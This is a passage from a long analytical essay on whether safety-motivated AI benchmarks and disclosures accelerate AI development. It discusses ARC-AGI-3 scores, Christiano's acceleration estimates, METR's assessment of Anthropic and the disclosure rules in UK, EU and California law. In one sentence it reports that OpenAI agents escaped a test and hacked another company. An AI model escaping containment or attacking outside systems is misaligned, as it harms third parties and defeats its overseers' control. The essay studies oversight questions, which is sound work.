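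A speedup of a few days may matter more at some times than at others. Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI safety on forums, calls the period from late 2026 "crunch time". He thinks companies will more likely than not start a loop of AI systems improving AI within three years, and that a small number of people may decide a great deal within days or weeks. If he is right, a small speedup now is more dangerous than the same speedup was in 2023.

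### How long benchmarks last

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so an AI agent has to explore each one to learn how it works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

Just over five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Buntz (2026) reported the launch result in the trade magazine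 *Research & Development World* on 3 September.

By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models still had some room to improve with the standard harness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

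Other benchmarks have lasted longer. ARC Prize launched the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By December the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

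| Benchmark | Released | Later score | Time between | Four months as a share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Mar 2026 | 99.9% (Sept 2026) | 5.3 months | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Mar 2026 | 79% (Nov 2026) | 7.5 months | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | 95.8% (Nov 2026) | 20 months | 20% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 74.2% with tools (Nov 2026) | 21 months | 19% |

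If an equally strong substitute is certain to arrive d months late, the displacement formula makes the builder responsible for d of the L months' worth of acceleration. The last column gives the builder's share of the benchmark's effect when the substitute is four months late. This share will fall for benchmarks that still have room for higher scores, because their L is still growing.

The amount left over is four months' worth in every row. A late substitute excuses less of the harm when the benchmark has a short life, though the short life doesn't make the original more harmful. Someone who built ARC-AGI-3 and expected a rival four months later could hardly say that most of its effect would have happened anyway.

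These lifetimes depend on when you start counting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* described the first three games in August 2025. Counting from then, the benchmark lasted about a year before GPT-6 Astra's result, and four months is only a third of that. Builders also find it hard to predict how long a benchmark will last. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even on games the systems could solve. But with the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels.

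### Whether the benchmark caused the progress

Even when models master a benchmark within months, developers might have made the same progress without it as a target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, along with the ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games and is unlikely to have caused the gains in mathematics and hacking. General improvements to the model probably raised all three scores, although training for many benchmarks at once could produce the same pattern.

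Anthropic's results also suggest that having a benchmark to aim at isn't enough to produce a high score. Its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, a month before Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Anthropic had known about the benchmark for months by then. A difference in harness may explain part of the gap, but the smaller model probably lacked the ability to solve the games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small also scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring around 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

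Some of the apparent progress came from changes in testing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI had already published *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about gains that required no new model. Such gains don't make AI more capable, but they show that OpenAI's staff cared enough about the benchmark to work on their score.

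Even real progress on a benchmark may be weak evidence of progress in the ability that people care about. In a discussion that Jurkovic started in 2024, a participant expected AI to be able to automate at least 40% of machine learning research by the time models scored 90% on the full SWE-bench. A later comment lowered the figure to about 15% for the easier SWE-bench Verified. A builder who makes high scores arrive sooner may therefore speed up the underlying ability much less.

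If general progress made ARC-AGI-3 too easy by September, a substitute released in late July would have been useful for only about six weeks and probably couldn't have influenced how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Most of the original's effect would then be due to its early release. But if general progress was responsible for the scores, the original had very little effect, and the three quarters of it due to early release would also be small.

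### Christiano's guesses from 2023

Even if a benchmark speeds up AI, some of the lost time may be regained later. Christiano argued this in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the team that became METR. His numbers were personal guesses, and he didn't present the argument as complete.

At the time, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano worried that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, they would leave many easy improvements until agents became profitable, then make them all at once. Making some of these improvements earlier would leave fewer to make then, so he guessed that each day of acceleration from improving agents would be offset by about half a day of slowdown later.

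He also thought later days were worth more. As AI became visibly dangerous, more researchers would work on the risks, they could study systems closer to the ones that mattered, and governments would pay more attention. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI systems was probably worth twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more.

These guesses fit into a short formula. If a day of acceleration returns r days later, and each of those is worth v days now, the net gain from the acceleration, in present days, is:

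rv − 1

If half of the lost day is regained later (r = 0.5) and later days are worth twice as much (v = 2), the acceleration does no net harm. If v is 4, the same acceleration gains the equivalent of one day. If no time is regained, the whole day is lost, however valuable later days are. Christiano thought that losing a day and regaining half of one would probably be a good trade, which implies a v above 2.

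His "wild guess" that sharing information does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm also includes the benefits of better understanding. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent, because both governments and AI companies take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. People outside the field would learn the most, since those who work with the models every day already know what the models can do. The people trying hardest to speed up AI were also running short of chips, money and trained staff, so attracting more enthusiasts would help them less.

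Christiano doubted that progress depended much on who had an idea first. Several people discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently, but he thought it failed to spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. People had also independently developed several similar tools for building agents before those tools worked in practice.

Like a new prompting method, a benchmark can come too early, but a substitute for a benchmark would probably take longer to appear. A researcher can try a new prompting method in an afternoon, whereas a benchmark like TheAgentCompany takes a large team months to build.

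### How the guesses have aged

Christiano's guess of half a day depended on low investment in agents. In a footnote, he explained that speeding up every part of AI by a day must bring powerful AI exactly a day closer, so the average return across all parts is zero. Areas with little investment return more than the average because they have more room to expand later, while areas with a lot of investment return less.

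Investment in agents is no longer small. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra for using computers, browsing the web and doing professional work, and AI companies now spend heavily on environments for training agents. By Christiano's reasoning, speeding up agents by a day in 2026 should give back less than half a day later. If it gives back only 0.2 days, and later days are still worth twice as much, each day of acceleration now is a net loss equivalent to 0.6 days.

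Christiano thought the return was probably still positive for all software progress, but well below zero for more or better computing hardware. A benchmark that mainly attracts money for data centres may therefore do more harm than one that helps researchers improve their software.

There is no obvious sign of the later slowdown that Christiano's argument predicts. Leading models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to more than 60% on the standard harness in just over five months. This doesn't refute him, because progress might have been faster if companies had ignored agents until 2026.

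The claim that later time is more valuable has held up better, but it now counts against acceleration. In 2023, accelerating meant losing a less valuable day to gain part of a more valuable one later. If Jurkovic is right that the most important period has begun, any day lost now is one of the more valuable ones, and little time remains to regain part of it. Jurkovic also expects attention to AI risk to "skyrocket", but wants AI companies and outside organisations to practise slowing development now, because it will be too late to start once progress speeds up. If later days are useful only to people who have prepared, losing preparation time makes those days less valuable.

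The estimate of 5 to 10 times as much good as harm also needs revising. Christiano expected information about capabilities to matter most in the few years after 2023, when AI was most likely to surprise people. He thought dangerous capabilities would become increasingly obvious after that. So the public probably learns less from a benchmark released now than it would have from a similar one in 2023, unless the new one tests something people still underestimate.

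### Safety researchers as early movers

The replaceability argument assumes that others would have made the same progress a little later. A forum participant disputed this in an exchange about whether recruiting people to AI safety speeds up AI. The critic argued that people who think for themselves about advanced AI accelerate it by providing "a conceptual roadmap for what comes next", and that many then work on it themselves. In the critic's view, most other researchers talk about human-level AI only because it has become socially acceptable, and do much less original thinking about it.

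The critic's main example was Anthropic. Its staff took self-improving AI much more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, which helped the company catch up from very far behind. The critic also thought that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, underestimated how much METR contributes to acceleration.

A defender of recruitment agreed that safety researchers had sped up AI in the past, but thought this was because few others then took human-level AI seriously. Safety researchers did a fairly small share of all work on AI capabilities, but a much larger share of the work by people who expected AI to reach human level, so they helped create the leading companies. Now that the idea is widely known, one more believer should make much less difference. The defender admitted that this wasn't clear-cut and asked for better arguments or data.

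The critic replied that helping to create those companies should count as capabilities work, which would make the safety community responsible for a very significant fraction of the past decade's progress. Another participant answered that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits the same way, including a long public record of concern about AI risk.

The Anthropic example is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because Anthropic's staff trained models as well as thinking ahead. A benchmark can lead developers to pursue an ability they had overlooked, and in that case a substitute might not have appeared for years. This is less likely for AI research skills, since OpenAI and METR had both released tests of them by the end of 2024, and ARC Prize is now exploring how to evaluate self-improving AI. The METR staff member who defended the time horizon chart believed that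 companies were already aiming for self-improving AI, while the critic believed that most of their researchers didn't take it seriously. They could both be right if the companies' leaders set the direction, in which case another benchmark of AI research would give those leaders little new guidance.

In a separate discussion, a forum participant argued that if others are bound to discover an idea while building advanced AI, a safety researcher can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, then discuss it freely. A benchmark builder could likewise hold back finished tasks until a rival releases a similar test. The public would lose a few months of warning, but the builder would not be responsible for giving developers an early target. Waiting makes the most sense when the builder is confident that a rival will publish soon. It is hardest to justify if the only likely substitute is a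 company's private test, because the public may never learn anything from it.

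## Whether companies' internal evaluations can replace public ones

A company's private test can still inform the public if the company publishes the results. Companies do this mainly in system cards, which they release with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Under premise 4, the public would learn less from these results than from an independent benchmark. Premise 5, that the safety-motivated builder mainly adds transparency, matters little unless somebody outside the companies uses the information.

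### Five checks

A published score is more useful to outsiders when they can see the tasks, compare companies, rerun the test, trust the scorer, and learn the result in time to respond. The table applies these five checks to an example of each kind of test.

| Check | Internal evaluation in a system card | Benchmark published by a company | Commercial leaderboard | Independent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
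| Example | Anthropic's internal capabilities index | OpenAI's MLE-bench and GDPval | Mercor's APEX | METR's time horizon |
| Can outsiders see the tasks? | No | All of MLE-bench's, and 220 of GDPval's 1,320 | Only 100 separate example cases | Some; METR keeps many private |
| Can they compare companies? | Only if the company also tests its rivals' models | Yes, if someone runs the rivals' models | Yes | Yes, for the models METR has tested |
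| Can they run it again? | No | Yes, for the released tasks | Not on the scored cases | Not in full, but METR's raw results are public |
| Can they trust the scorer? | The company marks its own models | The company has a stake in the result, but others can check it | Mercor earns most of its revenue from companies that build models | Donors fund METR, but companies supply its access to models |
| Do they learn in time? | On release at the earliest, though the company knows sooner | Usually on release | After release | After release, and for some models never |

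Independent evaluators often hide their tasks so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator because they can't check the answers themselves, which is reasonable if the evaluator has no stake in the score. With an internal evaluation, outsiders can't see the tasks and the scorer isn't neutral.

A benchmark that a company publishes, such as MLE-bench, is a much better substitute than an internal test, because anyone can run it on any model they have access to. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful when the substitute is a published benchmark, and most plausible when it is a test that stays inside the company.

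### What readers of a system card have to take on trust

Anthropic has repeatedly reported on whether its models speed up its own research. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported that all the company's tests of AI research skill were close to saturation. Anthropic also surveyed the employees who used the model most. Their median estimate of their own speed-up was twofold, and the mean was over threefold. *wunan's Shortform* quoted the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the survey figures were too high but saw "very little evidence ruling out" a dramatic acceleration. The tests had become too easy to settle the question, and outsiders couldn't repeat the survey.

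Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, shows how little outsiders could conclude from this number. Redwood considered a straightforward reading, that the model was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. It thought a gain that large very unlikely, but it had to ask whether Anthropic had meant this.

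Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, who helped lead METR's time horizon project, argued that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed. They were arguing over assumptions because Anthropic had published the amount of code merged rather than a measure of research output.

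Companies also summarise evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests of AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

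Anthropic released its next risk report in August, in a public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their statements about acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold.

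METR could correct this impression only because it had seen the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed, so outsiders could not respond in July if a warning was due then.

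### A company index built on a public one

The best-documented of Anthropic's internal measures began outside the company. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form:

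expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method finds the values that best fit all the known results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect their tests.

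Anthropic adapted Epoch's published code for its own use and called the result AECI. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the institute and its index, describes AECI as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. AECI scores are hard to compare with Epoch's public scores because few results connect Epoch's data with Anthropic's. Adding ten points to every capability score and every difficulty score in one group leaves all the predictions within that group unchanged, so only results that connect the groups can align the two scales.

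A ratio of growth rates avoids this problem. If AECI rose twice as fast this year as last year, shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change that ratio. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden benchmarks are good, or whether Anthropic has trained its models more heavily for some of them.

AECI also complicates premise 2. Under the replaceability argument, a company's internal evaluation would exist whether or not outsiders built anything. But Anthropic took this one from a public project and relied on public data for most of its models. The company could surely have invented some way of averaging its test results, but the outside work supplied a ready-made method and rivals' scores for comparison. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind that method, so safety funding wasn't the only reason the method existed.

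### Figures that only a company could supply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and closely resembles the bits-per-byte measure that Ettinger and colleagues used to choose Olmo 3's data. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

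Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

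A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures behind the first objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower. Anyone who tracked only loss would have missed much of the progress that came from teaching models to reason.

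Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how high they are. They also can't run the test on an unreleased model or check the numbers. Kaplan's figures therefore fail most of the five checks, though he offered to work with OpenAI and others on shared measures.

Kaplan's disclosure still gave outsiders information that no benchmark could have. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user saw this as bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because a powerful model might need less computing power than the monitors were looking for. Vladimir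 Nesov commented that "most" left room for the strongest models, such as Mythos, to have used more, so outsiders were still guessing which models this unusually open disclosure covered.

Openness of this kind can also help competitors, a drawback that benchmark scores mostly avoid. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as admitting that the loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Internal figures can reveal how a company is making progress as well as how much. An independent test of a finished model mainly reveals how much, so it may offer more transparency for the same amount of help to rivals.

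### Outsiders with inside access

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to inform the public without publishing everything. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research was done by AI, how well people oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power. Anthropic also planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

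By then METR staff were already working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free.

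METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Growth on AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

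*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That pattern no longer held once METR added the scores of models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. Public benchmarks would probably not have revealed this so clearly. Independent benchmark builders usually test a model after its release, so they can't warn anyone about a stronger model that the company is already using.

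The weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that readers can't examine most of the evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it stated its main conclusions freely.

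Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended on the company for much of its data, although it could question staff about the data.

Other reviewers have had less material to work with. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and two colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of whether its models might act against their users or the company. They worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. A company holds far more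 data on its models than Barnes's team could examine in this way, and the company decides how much more to share.

Under these arrangements, the public learns something from a private test, so s is no longer 0 as it was in the earlier formula for transparency. Suppose every company already has an equally good internal evaluation, and disclosures give the public a quarter of what an independent benchmark would, so that s = 0.25. Over 12 months, the independent builder still adds 9 months' worth of knowledge. If the disclosures also arrive four months late, the builder adds 10. The company's researchers see the results at once, so the delay can be much longer for the public than for developers, and d should be set separately in the two formulas.

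### What a public score lets outsiders do

After METR published its assessment, people without access to Anthropic began to test the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling in overall progress would imply for researchers. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI improves through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each once contributed one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If methods had contributed two thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for methods improving two to three times as fast.

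Researchers also need computing power to try out new methods. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range therefore implies a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelve.

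The estimated increase in labour depends heavily on the acceleration figure used. When METR included other companies' models in its AECI analysis, the acceleration fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. If methods and computing power contribute equally, a factor of 1.4 means methods are improving 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about 3.2 times as much labour.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still in use when METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) also used Epoch's public index to challenge METR's explanation. The leading score on the index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, because of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic had simply gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, and its coding agents had little to do with the speedup.

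Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which gives some support for treating them as a cause. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but believes that AI is now responsible for most of it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this belief.

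The dispute is good evidence for premise 4. Because the index was public, someone outside the AI companies could propose a rival explanation and show the data behind it. But no outsider could settle the question, because the evidence that might have settled it was private.

### What the law requires companies to show

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The office can request technical documents, but it must protect trade secrets. Developers must publish a summary of their training data but not their full evaluation results, so the Act does more to inform regulators than the public.

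California has the most direct rules in the United States. A law it passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including what role outside evaluators played. Developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries about the risks of using models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law doesn't require them to release their test questions.

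California's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that line, although some of them advanced the frontier. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger training runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. A benchmark that measures capability directly could help regulators find models that a compute threshold misses.

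Britain still relies on AI companies to submit their models for testing voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the country's AI Security Institute. That month, after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked another company, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By December, the government had said in a written answer that its institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). But a company that can decline a test also controls whether anyone outside learns the result.

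Another committee found that it could demand little from Anthropic. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

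In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that had to judge the risks. A confidential copy would help legislators without revealing anything to competitors, but the public would still have to take the legislators' word for what it contained.

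### Whether anyone acts on the results

Even a benchmark that passes all five checks achieves little if nobody acts on its results. In the EA Forum discussion that Charlie_Guthmann started in February 2026, Nick Laing shared Michael Dickens's doubt that results ever lead anyone to act.

Many companies have frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie tests for them to decisions about developing or releasing a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Open Philanthropy counted 16 companies that signed frontier safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Such commitments depend on accurate tests, but the company usually runs the tests and decides whether its model's capabilities are dangerous enough to require a response.

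Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met it. Cotra and others relied on a number from AECI, which uses a method that Epoch AI had made public. An outside benchmark project therefore helped people hold a company to its own policy, though the scores were Anthropic's and Cotra's conclusion didn't oblige the company to do anything.

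The strongest reactions in late 2026 are hard to credit to outside benchmarks. White explained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down because progress was accelerating. Amodei made that call two months before METR published, and he had long had access to the company's own data. When David Reed, a British MP, asked the government about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, the minister replied without mentioning the reasons for the pause or any test behind it.

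METR's assessment, by contrast, visibly affected people with no inside knowledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered it the day it appeared, and Byrne's committee wrote to Anthropic 22 days later. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to go further and subpoena the company. The assessment had led to demands for more information, which fall well short of a rule or a delayed release but are more than one would expect given Dickens and Laing's doubts.

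Governments also use outside benchmarks, including in the British and American institutes' tests of new models before release. The AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and lists benchmarks among the criteria for doing so. METR says it gives the European AI Office technical help. None of this proves that a score has ever stopped a release, but some officials now have the legal power to act on a benchmark and a reason to want one that the company being judged did not write.

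## What happens when every builder and funder reasons this way

The calculations so far cover one builder's decision and hold everyone else's fixed. This can mislead when the people who would have built the substitute use the same argument. If each safety organisation builds the benchmark because another would otherwise do so, each may be right that its own effect is small, even though the benchmark would not exist without the group.

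### Three teams and one funder

Suppose a funder worried about AI risk offers one grant for a test of AI research skills, and three equally good teams apply. Nobody else would pay for such a test. The benchmark will be useful for 12 months and will speed up AI progress by ten days in total. Team A wins the grant. If Team A had turned it down, Team B would have released an equally strong benchmark a month later.

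Under the displacement formula, Team A is responsible for one month's worth of the acceleration, or about 0.8 days. Teams B and C are responsible for none of it because they built nothing. No team is responsible for the other nine days, but the funder could have prevented all ten by withholding funding.

| Decision | What would happen instead | Acceleration due to the decision |
|---|---|---:|
| Team A accepts the grant | Team B builds it a month later | 0.8 days |
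| All three teams are willing to build it | Nobody builds it | 10 days |
| The funder offers the grant | Nobody builds it | 10 days |
| The funder offers the grant, but a second funder might have | 50% chance of an equal benchmark six months later | 7.5 days |

These figures don't have to add up to ten, because each is the effect of a different decision. The three teams have as much power as the funder, but only if they act together. The funder can use Team A's excuse only if another funder would step in, and two funders could each claim that the other would provide the money, just as the teams make this kind of claim about each other.

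Some well-known benchmarks shared a funder. Open Philanthropy supported TheAgentCompany, and it counts Cybench and LAB-Bench among the achievements of its first call for proposals. These test office work, hacking and biology, so none was a substitute for another. But all three partly reflect one funder's decision, which makes them weaker evidence that many people build benchmarks than three independently funded ones would be.

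Other benchmarks had different backers, including OpenAI and Mercor. Open Philanthropy's slides launching its call for proposals, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, gave AgentBench, MLAgentBench and GAIA as examples of agent benchmarks. None of the three came out of the call. METR's predecessor wasn't eligible to apply, because Ajeya Cotra, who ran the call, is married to Paul Christiano, who headed the predecessor's parent organisation. One safety funder may therefore have been decisive for particular benchmarks, but not for the supply as a whole.

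### Which substitutes to count

In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) discussed cases in which each person does the best they can given what the others do, but the group does worse than it could have. He had argued in an earlier book that people in some of these cases should consider the effects of what they do together, but he now thought this was a mistake. A group can act wrongly even if no member does, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. But a group makes no decision beyond those of its members, so each member should still ask what their own choice is likely to change.

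This is the best reply to the charge of circularity. The right figure for Team A is 0.8 days, and blaming Team A for all ten would be a mistake if it could not influence the others.

Other people's decisions may depend on what they expect you to do. Suppose Teams A and B both think that a certain benchmark would do more harm than good. Team A expects Team B to publish it with the answers, so Team A plans to publish a safer version first, keeping the answers private. Team B has the same plan because it expects the same of Team A. Each team is right to build if the other would, but if each expected the other not to build, neither would, and both would prefer that.

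Parfit compares such a position to standing on the lower of two peaks, where anyone who moves alone goes downhill. He adds that a "credible joker" could put people there by telling each that the other will choose the worse option. A false rumour that a rival benchmark is nearly finished could have the same effect.

Parfit thought that people who knowingly share an aim can often predict that the others will go for the outcome they all think best. Safety organisations can also ask one another about their plans. But this won't prevent a company from building a substitute if it wants the benchmark for commercial reasons.

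A builder should therefore estimate the chance of each kind of substitute separately. Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone would release an equally strong benchmark four months later, but only a 40% chance that someone outside the safety community would. If the original is useful for 12 months, a single team is responsible for 4.4 months' worth of acceleration and the safety community for 8.8. The team should use the smaller figure when deciding alone whether to accept a grant, and the larger one when helping to decide what the whole community does, for example by writing advice for other builders or negotiating an agreement to keep tasks private.

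The community can also claim more of the credit for transparency if the likely substitutes from other safety organisations would have been public, because those substitutes count as the community's own work.

### The unilateralist's curse

A builder might also take other people's willingness to build a benchmark as a sign that building it is reasonable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a mistake. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

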